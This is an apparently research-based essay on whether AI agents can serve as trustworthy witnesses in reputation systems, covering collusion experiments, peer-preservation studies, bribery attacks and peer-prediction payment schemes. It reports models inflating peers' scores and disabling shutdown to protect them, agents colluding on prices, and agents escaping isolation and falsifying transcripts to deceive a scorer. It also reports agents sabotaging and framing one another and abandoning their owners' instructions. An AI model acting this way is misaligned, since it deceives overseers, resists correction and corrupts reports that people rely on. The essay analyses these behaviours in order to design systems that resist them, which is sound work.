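Agents that resemble each other may also collude if they can talk to each other. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Any seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so competition should push the price down to cost. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

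The agents began to collude almost immediately after the researchers gave them a private channel. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with identical costs would also match in a fully competitive market, at a price close to cost. Anthropic doesn't say what price the agents settled on, so the agreed price floors are much better evidence of collusion than the matching prices.

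Neither version involved witness reports. A public registry of ratings resembles the board of listings, because each witness can see what the others have posted and adjust. But a seller earns more as soon as the market price rises, whereas a witness gains from a false report only if something rewards it. The reward might be a good rating in return, or it might come from a reputation system that judges witnesses by whether they agreed with the final decision, as Johnson's protocol does. A witness judged this way does well by predicting the others' votes, whatever its own evidence. Johnson's protocol hides the votes, so witnesses can't adjust to them, but copies of one model can still arrive at the same guess about how the others will vote.

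Agents in Anthropic's tests were also bad at sustaining cooperation that would have benefited them. They could communicate while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but all do better if nobody defects than if everyone does. They all adopted the same strategy, then all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. A cartel of identical agents might break up just as suddenly.

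### Raising a colleague's score

An AI witness may also file a false report when it has nothing to gain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all eight acted, without being told to, to protect another model from being shut down. The models misreported the peer's performance, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to obey or copied the peer's files to safety.

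Misreporting is the behaviour relevant to witnesses. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes scenarios in which a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model assess a second AI agent. In one, the model reads a year of financial data and grades the agent from A to C. In another, it scores 20 of the agent's responses. Company policy is to shut down any agent that gets a C or whose average score falls below a set threshold. The researchers chose the data so that an accurate assessment always meant shutdown.

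The model also has a record of 47 earlier rounds of cooperation games with the agent it is assessing. These games are unrelated to the work under review. The record gives the agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, depending on the condition.

Models sometimes grade generously for ordinary reasons, so the researchers ran the same assessment without any mention of shutdown and subtracted the result:

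inflation rate = share of runs with a passing score when failure means shutdown − share with a passing score when it doesn't

If a model passes the failing agent in 30 of 50 runs under the shutdown policy and in 10 of 50 without it, the inflation rate is 40 percentage points. Subtracting the pass rate without the policy separates protective lying from leniency, which comparing Qwen and Gemma as evaluators could not do.

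The study's best-known figure, 99%, does not estimate how often an AI witness would lie for a colleague. The abstract reports that peer-preservation reached "up to 99%", but this covers all four behaviours together, with no separate figure for inflated scores. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, reports a rate of 99.7% for disabling the shutdown process, which is sabotage and involves no false report.

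*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction. The models tilted their assessments in the peer's favour even after bad past relations, and more so after good ones. With 50 runs per setting, the replication could not confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran its unchanged test on Gemini 3 Flash. The likely explanation, according to the replication, is that the model behind the name had changed, which is the same problem that Hu and colleagues raised about reputations for AI agents.

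The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, protection for the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that AI agents side with their own kind. It also suggests that requiring witnesses from different model families wouldn't remove protective lying.

### How far the staged reviews carry over

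These assessments are closer to witness reports than exams or pricing games are, because a model examined someone's work and filed a score that was supposed to determine what happened next. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) concludes that a manager agent may misjudge the agents it supervises if it believes a poor review could lead to their shutdown.

But in the scenarios, the model had a record of warm relations with its peer, and honest reporting always triggered a policy that would end the peer's existence. A buyer who reports a late translation usually loses the seller only some business, and may have no history with the seller beyond that job. Fortune notes that researchers at Google DeepMind had linked earlier results on self-preservation to the wording of the prompts, and the wording could explain these results too. The follow-up study varies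 several of these features, for example by using real company names and pairing each model with a peer from another family.

Not every model lied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 often refused the task and gave the shutdown as the reason. A refusal deprives the relying party of a report, which is much less harmful than giving it a false one. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 and sorted their behaviour into three profiles: overriding the rules, refusing on principle and complying fully.

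Yang found the largest effect in models that assessed themselves. When the scenario mentioned a peer, the rate at which GPT-4o acted to preserve itself rose from 1% to 43%, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2% to 83%. A witness system wouldn't normally count a subject's reports about itself, but these results show how strongly a detail about the surroundings can change what a model reports.

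If protective lying does occur in real markets, it will be hard to police. Each witness lies independently, so there are no messages or payments to find, and rewards for exposing cartels would not help. The experiment measured inflation against reports made when nothing was at stake for the peer, which suggests that a relying party could reduce the lying by asking for an assessment without saying what depends on it. This would work for a private enquiry, but not on a public registry, where everybody knows what the ratings are for.

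### Isolated agents that found one another

Experiments leave open whether AI agents would coordinate on a large scale without an experimenter setting up the situation. Agents did so in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them on computer-security tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated contacted one another and coordinated. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The three researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them.

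The falsifications found were small tests, though more elaborate ones may have gone unnoticed. In the cases examined, the agents meant to deceive an automated scorer rather than a person.

None of these agents was reporting on a trading partner, and most of them shared an aim, whereas buyers in a market may not. The incident still weakens two assumptions that designers of a reputation system might make. One is that AI witnesses are independent because their operators have kept them apart. Knight and Leveson's programmers apparently obeyed the instruction not to confer, but these agents found a way around their isolation. The other is that an agent's reports can be checked against its own record of its work, which provides no independent check if the agent can alter it.

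The agents' reasoning also showed a general inclination to help their peers. This fits the peer-preservation results, and it appeared here without a staged shutdown or a written history of friendly games. But the evidence comes from one company's models in one unusual episode, and the agents had strong reasons of their own to share information.

### Copies that sabotaged one another

Agents built on the same model don't always take one another's side. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The three jobs could not all succeed. The copies soon treated one another as deliberate opponents, and every model Anthropic tested turned to sabotage. Some agents planted harmful code and made it look like another agent's work, and an investigator might accept that code as evidence against the wrong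 agent.

Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, a more capable model, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

The sabotage is good evidence that AI agents do not automatically ally with one another. The models were identical and could have recognised one another's situation, but their tasks set them at odds. On this evidence, a buyer's agent would have no special loyalty to a seller's agent just because both run on Claude, and agents working for competing sellers might falsely blame each other even if they run on the same model.

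The truces are less reassuring for the agents' owners. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide whose language would be used, and the losers then abandoned their owners' instructions. One agent looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own side. Agents acting as witnesses could settle conflicts in a similar way, for instance by agreeing on a shared report when their owners wanted separate ones. This is an inference, since the agents in the test were negotiating over software.

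### When the relying party is an AI agent

The buyer that reads the witnesses' reports may also be an AI agent, and Anthropic tested this case. In each episode, a listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't see. It relied on four scouts, each of which reported part of the truth. The scouts were scripted, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The listener received no warning that any scout might be unreliable.

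The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the lies. If a scout said a road was fast and two others said it was slow, the listener had reason to discount that scout from then on. Anthropic compared each model with a simple rule that accepted every report and another that excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models on the routing task fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order across four scenarios.

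This is among the few experiments here that used actual witness reports, but only one of its four scouts lied. The exclusion rule can fail when two liars support each other. If both lie about a road that only one honest scout has seen, they both contradict the honest scout, and the rule excludes it. In a market, buyers often describe different deals, so a false report may not contradict any other report.

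Anthropic's second test rewarded trust instead of suspicion. In a hidden-profile task, a group has enough information to make the right choice, but the facts that everybody shares point to the wrong one. Suppose four agents must choose between two translators. All four know the same three good things about the first translator, and each also knows a different bad thing about him. Each agent prefers the first translator because it knows three points in his favour and only one against, although the group together knows four against.

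Groups of four agents discussed such cases and then voted, with 400 episodes per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. So the agents could weigh the evidence, but they lost much of it in discussion, either because no agent mentioned a fact or because no agent insisted on it once the group had started to agree.

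This suggests that AI witnesses in a reputation system shouldn't confer before they report. A relying party that collects each report separately and gives them all to one agent is closer to the setup that was right almost every time. But the facts in that test were all true. If some reports are lies, the single agent has to do what the listener did with the four scouts.

Anthropic points out that the two tests conflict. An agent that becomes more suspicious of every unusual report will catch more liars but also dismiss the one honest witness who noticed the mistranslated contract. A relying party needs to know when to be suspicious, and it can't learn that from the number of witnesses on each side.

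### What gossip and ratings do to AI agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren and colleagues, 2025; "MASs" are multi-agent systems) presents RepuNet as a way to stop cooperation among AI agents from breaking down by having them build reputations among themselves. Each agent keeps one record of how it judges others and another of how it thinks they judge it. It updates these after direct encounters and after hearing gossip, then decides whom to stay connected to.

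*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents already in the population. It also notes that in earlier work by Vallinder and Hughes, the emergence of cooperation over generations of agents depended on favourable starting conditions. Its own system, ALIGN, uses only self-interested agents, which pass on written judgements instead of scores. A written judgement can include circumstances that a score leaves out, such as a translation being late because the buyer changed the text.

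These experiments test whether agents cooperate more when others will hear about their conduct. More cooperation wouldn't settle whether the gossip stays accurate when some agents can profit by spreading lies together, because members of a cartel also cooperate well with one another.

Another experiment rated the witnesses themselves. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the peer review of scientific papers with language models as reviewers. Each reviewer had an Elo rating, a running score like those used in chess, and in some conditions reviewers could remember earlier rounds. The ratings made the area chair's final decisions more accurate, but the reviewers also adapted their strategy to exploit the rating system without putting more effort into their reviews.

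## Paying witnesses for truthful reports

The AI reviewers in Huang and colleagues' simulation adapted to their ratings without putting more effort into their reviews. A buyer's agent could do the same, because checking a translation takes work and nobody can see whether the agent checked. One response is to pay witnesses, and to pay them more for honest reports. The reputation system can pay for accuracy if it has ground truth. Otherwise it can only pay a witness according to how its report relates to other witnesses' reports, a method called peer prediction.

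### One report as a forecast of another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction for online feedback in 2005. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains and extends the idea. Your own experience changes what you expect other customers to say. For example, if a plumber does good work for you, you should think it more likely that the next customer will be satisfied too. The system therefore treats your report as a forecast of another customer's report and pays you according to how accurate the forecast was. The payments are set so that you expect to earn most by reporting what you saw, if the other customer is honest.

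In Jurca and Faltings's example, 80% of plumbers are good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones satisfy 15%. A satisfied customer should put the probability that the next one is satisfied at 0.87, and a dissatisfied customer should put it at 0.39. The system pays $1.54 if two reports are both "good", $2.62 if both are "bad", and nothing if they differ.

A satisfied customer expects 0.87 × $1.54, or $1.34, for an honest report and $0.34 for a lie. A dissatisfied customer expects $1.60 for an honest report and $0.60 for a lie. Honesty pays $1 more in both cases, so honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no customer gains by lying if the others report honestly.

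But there are other equilibria. Two customers who always say "good" earn $1.54 each time, compared with an average of $1.41 for two honest ones. Two who always say "bad" earn $2.62, so the payments favour false blame. Jurca and Faltings show that in any truthful scheme of this kind that compares each report with only one other, at least one of the two uniform reports pays better than the truth.

A simpler market shows the flaw more clearly. Suppose good and bad sellers are equally common, two witnesses each independently see the truth 90% of the time, and the system pays each witness 1 when their reports match. Honest witnesses match when both are right (0.81) or both are wrong (0.01), so each earns 0.82 on average. If both always report "good", each earns 1 without checking anything.

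### Subtracting empty agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a repair that works when each witness reports on several subjects. The system pays for a match on the same subject, then subtracts the rate at which the two witnesses' reports match across different subjects:

payment = match on the same subject − match rate across different subjects

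In the simple market, honest reports about two different sellers match half the time, so honest witnesses earn 0.82 − 0.50, or 0.32. Witnesses who always say "good" always match, so they earn 1 − 1, or 0. Witnesses who toss a coin also earn 0.

For witnesses with accuracy *p* in a market where a share *g* of sellers is good, the average payment for honesty is

2 × (2p − 1)² × g × (1 − g)

If 90% of sellers are good, this falls from 0.32 to 0.12, and if 99% are good, it falls to 0.013. Honest witnesses then agree nearly as often about different sellers as about the same one. The system can compensate by scaling up the payments, but in the 99% market it has to do so by a factor of about 25.

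Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays the witnesses more. One other equilibrium, in which both witnesses reverse every report, pays the same, since their reports still match 82% of the time and they still earn 0.32. But if there is even a small chance that some trusted rater reports on each subject, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium left, and the system doesn't need to identify the trusted rater.

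The proof also assumes that witnesses don't know whose reports the system will compare with theirs, and Dasgupta and Ghosh take this to rule out collusion. A cartel can still collude by agreeing in advance on a rule that each member can apply alone.

### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Witnesses could agree to call a seller good if its registration number is even and bad if it is odd. Their reports would always match on the same seller and match half the time across different sellers, so they would earn 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. Honest witnesses in the simple market could earn as much only by being right every time. If 90% of sellers are good, even perfectly accurate witnesses earn 0.18.

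A cartel that sells praise could profit more by basing its reports on whether each seller has paid it. If a share *s* of sellers pays, members who praise the payers and blame everyone else earn 2s(1 − s) from the system. For any share from 20% to 80%, that is at least the 0.32 they would earn by reporting honestly, and they also keep the bribes.

The cartel doesn't need to include every witness. Suppose half the sellers pay the cartel, regardless of quality. A member earns 0.5 when the system compares it with another member and 0 when it compares it with an honest witness. If it reported honestly, it would earn 0 when compared with a member and 0.32 when compared with an honest witness. Following the cartel's rule therefore earns more than honest reporting once members make up more than about 39% of the other witnesses.

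The same arithmetic applies to AI witnesses that aren't colluding. Suppose two buyers check sellers with the same model, which is right 70% of the time and misjudges the same sellers for both. Their reports always match, so each earns 0.5. If one of them switches to an independent tool that is right 90% of the time, its reports match the other's only 66% of the time, and its payment falls to 0.16. The payments therefore give witnesses a reason to use the most popular model, which reduces the diversity a relying party would want.

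Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no payment formula can completely remove the problem if the system pays on the basis of the reports alone and doesn't know in advance how the witnesses' observations are distributed. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student has to read an essay to judge its quality, but can see its length or grammatical mistakes at a glance.

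Suppose an irrelevant feature follows exactly the same statistical pattern among students as their real judgements of quality. The system can't distinguish reports based on the feature from reports based on quality, so it has to pay the same for both. Students can notice the feature at a glance, without the effort of reading, so every student is better off if they all report on the feature instead.

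This shows that the problem can arise under any such system, not that it always will. Gao and colleagues describe the evidence from experiments with people as mixed. Participants reported truthfully in some studies but colluded on uninformative reports in another.

### Checking a few reports against the truth

Gao and colleagues' remedy uses a small amount of ground truth. With some probability, the system gets a report from a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and pays the witness for agreeing with it. Otherwise it pays a fixed amount, whatever the witness said. Since no witness's payment depends on what other witnesses report, witnesses gain nothing by coordinating.

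Suppose the evaluator is always right, and the system pays $1 for a match with the evaluator on the same seller and deducts $1 for a match across different sellers. In the simple market, an honest report then earns an average of $0.90 − $0.50 = $0.40 when the system checks it, while a report based on the registration number earns an average of zero. If checking a translation costs a witness $0.04 in effort, the system needs to check 10% of reports, because 0.10 × $0.40 = $0.04.

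The system has to check more reports if it pays for the unchecked ones with Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer payment instead of a fixed amount. On the same $1 scale, the peer payment gives 0.5 to a group of witnesses who ignore quality and use the registration number, but only 0.32 to an honest group. The checks have to make up the difference, so the honest group does better only if the system checks at least 38% of reports. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer-prediction method they knew of that fits their definition, combining peer payment with checks never needs fewer checks than using a fixed payment.

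Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. The example suggests that this depends on how much the system can pay or deduct at a time. If a check is worth $10 instead of $1, checking 1% of reports is enough, and the average payment per report for accuracy is still four cents. The hybrid would need to check about 5%. But a single check can cost an unlucky witness $10, so the system must first hold a deposit or pay the witness a large enough fixed sum. Gao and colleagues avoid this issue by assuming that rewards are grades or points, which the system can give without spending money. The same researchers ran a peer-grading system of this kind in a large class over three years, and it worked well.

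Witnesses who are paid enough to do the work can still be bribed to lie. A false report reduces the chance of agreeing with the evaluator from 0.9 to 0.1. If 10% of reports are checked and a witness earns $1 for agreeing with the evaluator, a false report costs the witness an average of eight cents. To deter a $5 bribe, the system would have to raise that $1 to more than $62.50, or raise it by less and check far more often.

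### Which kinds of collusion payments can resist

Jurca and Faltings look for payments that resist collusion without any checks. Because even good plumbers sometimes do bad work, honest customers should sometimes disagree. Their system compares each report with at least three others and pays most when all but one of those agree with it. Unanimous reports earn little or nothing. Gunn and colleagues recommended a similar upper limit for results that look too consistent, but here the limit applies to the witnesses' pay.

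With four customers in the plumber example, the formula pays about $6.29 for a "good" report if exactly two of the other three also say "good", and about $12.37 for a "bad" report if exactly two of the others also say "bad". Honest customers earn $1.82 on average, while four customers who all say "good" regardless of their experience earn nothing. The cheapest payments that encourage honesty but don't resist collusion would cost $1.15 per honest report, so resisting collusion adds 67 cents per report.

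How much collusion this approach can resist depends on who colludes, how they coordinate and whether they can compensate one another. The table gives Jurca and Faltings's results, in which a "strategy" is a fixed rule such as "always say good" or "always say the opposite of what you saw".

| Who colludes | Coordination | Side payments | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All witnesses | Same strategy | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium, given at least four reports |
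| All witnesses | Different strategies, agreed before they see the work | No | Dishonest equilibria remain, but none is better for everyone |
| All witnesses | Different strategies, agreed after they see the work | No | No payments make honesty strictly better |
| Some witnesses | Same strategy | No | Simulations always found payments that work, but there is no general proof |
| Some witnesses | Different strategies | No | Honesty can be the only equilibrium |
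| Some witnesses | Different strategies | Yes | Payments can work even with one honest report, but may be very expensive |
| All witnesses | Different strategies | Yes | Resistance is impossible |

Side payments let a cartel compensate members who lose money by lying. Jurca and Faltings expect such transfers to be difficult between strangers. A single owner of many accounts doesn't need them, because it collects every account's payments. If that owner controls all the accounts, it will file whichever reports earn the most in total, and no payment scheme can make those reports depend on the truth.

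One honest report is enough for the payments to make truthful reporting profitable, even if one owner controls all the other witness accounts and the system doesn't know which report is honest. The owner can't be sure what that report will contain, so its best forecast still comes from what its own accounts saw, and it earns more by revealing this.

But the system depends on knowing how often good and bad sellers satisfy their customers, and how many accounts are colluding. The seller also has to offer everyone the same underlying quality. If a seller serves most customers well and cheats a few, an honest victim's report will look like a bad forecast. Anduin's guarantee also leaves out this case.

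Jurca and Faltings also measured the cost of resisting collusion in 5,000 randomly generated markets. When colluders couldn't make side payments, paying witnesses so that honesty was each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders did, cost almost nothing extra as long as less than a third of the witnesses colluded. Above a third, the cost grew exponentially. Jurca and Faltings also prove that no payments can do this once more than half collude. When colluders could make side payments, resisting collusion cost considerably more, and the cost grew exponentially once more than half of the witnesses colluded.

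These costs don't account for bribes from the seller. In the plumber example, a witness makes $1 more by being honest than by lying, so a $2 bribe would be enough to buy a false report. The system can raise that margin to $5 by multiplying every payment by five, but an honest report then costs an average of about $9. The system has to pay that for every report about every plumber, because it doesn't know which plumbers are offering bribes, while a dishonest plumber only pays for the false reports they need.

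### A bribe that may cost nothing

A briber may not have to pay anything to attack a system that pays witnesses for agreeing with the majority. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes such an attack on SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote at the same time on what is true. Buterin credits the idea to Andrew Miller. *P* is the system's ordinary reward, and epsilon is a small amount added to it.

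Suppose 21 witnesses vote on a bad seller and the system pays $1 to everyone in the majority. The seller promises $1.10 to anyone who votes "good", but only if the majority votes "bad". A witness then faces these payments:

| Its vote | If the majority votes "bad" | If the majority votes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (true) | $1.00 | $0 |
| "Good" (false) | $1.10 | $1.00 |

Voting "good" pays more in both columns. If all 21 witnesses follow this reasoning, the majority votes "good", so the seller doesn't owe the bribe, and the system pays each witness $1 for lying.

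An ordinary briber has to pay when the bribe succeeds. A history of Ethereum's Casper protocol from the Ethereum Foundation (2016) gives an example in which a briber changes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 6 units. The conditional bribe costs the briber nothing when it succeeds, because the system already rewards agreement, and it rewards agreement on a lie and on the truth equally. Another post from the Ethereum Foundation (2015) illustrates this with one case in which the truth is B and 20% of the voters are attackers or have taken bribes, and another in which the truth is A and 80% of the voters pretend that it is B. The votes look the same in both cases, so the protocol can't distinguish them.

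The attack works only if the witnesses believe the promise. A LessWrong post by DanielVarga (2015), *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* points out that a smart contract can make such a strange promise credible, because it locks in the money and pays automatically. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study how cheap bribery contracts that need no trust affect a cryptocurrency, and note that a contract can often verify that someone broke the rules and exchange the bribe for the act in a single step. A contract should also be able to verify a signed rating on a public registry easily. Hiding votes until voting closes, as Johnson's protocol does, wouldn't prevent this, since the contract can wait until the votes are public.

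A commenter on DanielVarga's post questioned whether lying is a dominant strategy, and the objection has some merit. Suppose 11 of the 21 witnesses vote "bad" and 10 vote "good". None of the 11 gains by switching, because its switch would change the majority and it would still earn $1. The attack then fails and the seller owes 10 × $1.10, or $11. But this outcome holds only if each of the 11 knows that its own vote is decisive. If any of them expects a larger majority for "bad", it can earn an extra ten cents by switching.

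*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, also argues that the plain system may be somewhat resistant, but that the usual mitigations are probably better. One is to pay voters in a token that should lose value if people discover that the votes were corrupt. This gives every voter a stake in the system's honesty, but people can discover corruption only with evidence from outside the vote.

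The stake also deters less when there are many small voters. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies bribes to the miners who maintain a blockchain. A small miner's decision barely changes the chance that an attack will succeed, and other people bear most of the damage if it does. An attacker can therefore bribe a majority for less than the miners together stand to lose. The same reasoning seems to apply to witnesses. If 1,000 witnesses each hold $10 of the token, each risks at most $10 and can assume that its own vote won't change the result. This counts against the claim that every added witness makes corruption more expensive.

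The conditional bribe is much less effective against Gao and colleagues' fixed payment with random checks. Under that scheme, a lie costs the witness eight cents on average, however many others lie. If the attack succeeds and the seller pays nothing, each liar is eight cents worse off on average, so lying is no longer always the best choice. The seller has to pay an ordinary bribe, and the system can raise the price of that bribe by checking more often or making each check worth more.

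### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on AI models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns the improvement:

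score = log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

If reading A's answer raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 0.2 to 0.6, A scores log 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, A scores −0.69.

This can reward a witness who disagrees with the others, unlike a payment for matching. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. For example, a buyer who explains that a contract mistranslates an obscure legal term may help the expert predict that less careful buyers will praise the translation.

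In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

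Smaller experts also distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones better. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can already predict most of the answer and gains little from the participants, whereas a weak one depends on them, so a misleading answer worsens its predictions more. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. If the result for smaller experts holds for models stronger than those tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, a relying party could use a small model to assess witnesses far more capable than that model.

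The scores are less reliable for individual reports. With a 360-million-parameter expert and 3-billion-parameter participants, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. For another pair of models, the figure was 44%, which is worse than chance. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging a translation may be closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

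The incentive must also affect the model's behaviour. According to Qiu et al., it does if the model trains on the scores or deliberately tries to maximise them. A buyer's agent whose owner collects the payment may do neither. The payment can still influence which model the owner chooses, but it gives the agent itself no reason to stop raising a colleague's reputation score.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a participant that deceives alone. One shows that a large pool of participants and experts can keep honesty approximately the best choice even when they start with different beliefs, as long as those beliefs come from the same population. This is an argument for having many varied witnesses, but it assumes that the other participants are honest.

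They also ran an initial test with several deceivers among four copies of the same model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Each deceiver was told only to mislead, and answered separately. Members of a cartel that agreed on a single lie would make one another's answers much easier to predict, and would probably score higher.

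## What holds a cartel of witnesses together

Cartel members who agree on a single lie depend on one another, because any of them could expose the rest. To hold together, the cartel needs a gain to share, a way for members to check that the others lied as agreed, and a punishment for those who didn't.

### When a member stays

Suppose *n* witnesses sell praise and earn a total of *G* per period, split equally. The reputation system offers a one-time reward *R* to a member who exposes the cartel, which ends it. A member who stays gets G/n now and again in every later period. It values each period's money at a fraction *d* of the previous period's. This discount factor is lower if the member is impatient or expects the cartel to collapse. The sum G/n × (1 + d + d² + …) equals G / (n(1 − d)), so the member stays if

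G / (n(1 − d)) ≥ R

Let G be $100 and R be $60. In a cartel of five, each member earns $20 per period and stays if *d* is at least 0.67. In a cartel of twenty, each earns $5 and stays only if *d* is at least 0.92.

This is probably the best argument for having many witnesses. A seller won't pay more for praise than it can gain by cheating, so the more witnesses it needs, the less it can pay each one, while the reward for exposing the cartel stays the same. In the earlier argument that large conspiracies leak, each member had a fixed chance of talking. Here, members also have more reason to talk as the cartel grows.

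Mutual suspicion makes large cartels weaker still. Suppose members discount the future only because each thinks every other member has a 1% chance of reporting in any period. With four others, *d* is 0.99^4, or about 0.96, and a place in the cartel is worth about $508. With nineteen others, *d* is about 0.83 and a place is worth about $29, so a member should take the $60.

But *d* also depends on the length of a period. If the cartel earns $100 a week, and its members discount the future by 10% a year and expect the cartel to last, the weekly *d* is about 0.998. In a cartel of twenty, each member's place is then worth about $2,700, and a $60 reward would break the cartel only if it had more than about 900 members. A modest reward therefore works only on a cartel whose members already expect it to be short-lived.

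### One owner, or twenty copies

An owner who controls all twenty accounts compares *R* with the whole gain, G / (1 − d). With the same $100 gain per period and $60 reward, the owner keeps quiet even if *d* is zero, because one period's gain exceeds the reward. The number of accounts makes no difference. The reward would tempt the owner only if it exceeded the value of the entire scheme. If that money came from outside the cartel, people could set up fake cartels and expose them to collect it.

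Copies of one model may act in the same way even if they have separate owners. Suppose each of twenty copies expects the other nineteen to make the same decision it does. If all twenty report at once and the system pays only the first, each has a one in twenty chance of the reward. With *n* copies, each compares its expected reward, R/n, with its share of the gains from continued collusion, G / (n(1 − d)). The *n* cancels, so each copy makes the same comparison as a single owner, R against G / (1 − d).

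It isn't clear that AI agents reason like this, and the identical agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at once. Either way, twenty copies don't provide twenty separate chances that one will defect.

### Checking that the others lied

A public registry of ratings lets anyone who buys reports check that the witnesses posted what they were paid to post, which a vote buyer can't do in a secret ballot. Under ERC-8004, for example, a cartel can look up each member's address and see whether the member posted the agreed score.

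A smart contract, like the one behind the conditional bribe, can then pay each member that posts the agreed rating. It can also hold collateral from each member, which the member forfeits by defecting. If *d* is 0.8, a place in the twenty-member cartel is worth $25, which is too little to outweigh a $60 reward. Collateral of just over $35 each would make up the difference, and the members would get it back if they all complied.

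The registry could make this harder by publishing only each seller's totals of good and bad reports. If the bad total rises from 6 to 7, the cartel can't tell whether a member told the truth or another customer complained. But relying parties would have to trust whoever counted the reports, and couldn't themselves weight the witnesses by past accuracy.

Secrecy also protects honest witnesses from threats. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study a principal who acts on a monitor's messages while the person being monitored threatens to punish likely whistleblowers. If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, the intervention reveals that the monitor complained. They conclude that the principal must deliberately weaken the link between complaints and interventions.

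For example, suppose a seller thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain buyer has complained. If the system investigates every complaint and nothing else, an investigation raises that estimate to 100%. If it also investigates 20% of the sellers who drew no complaint, an investigation raises the estimate only to 36%, so by retaliating the seller would often punish a buyer who had said nothing.

### Witnesses who side with the seller

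The smallest cartel has two members, the witness and the subject. Economists have studied this case as collusion between a supervisor and the person supervised, following Tirole's model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; published in a journal in 1986).

In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and tells the factory owner how many are faulty. The owner can't base anyone's pay on the true quality, because it becomes known too late or can be disputed. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

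Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Whenever an honest report would reduce the worker's pay, the engineer can hide the faults and the two can split the money the worker would have lost. The owner learns nothing from the reports, whatever the wage, and would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this result is extreme. If the owner can observe some outcome related to quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it. A reputation system needs some ground truth for the same reason.

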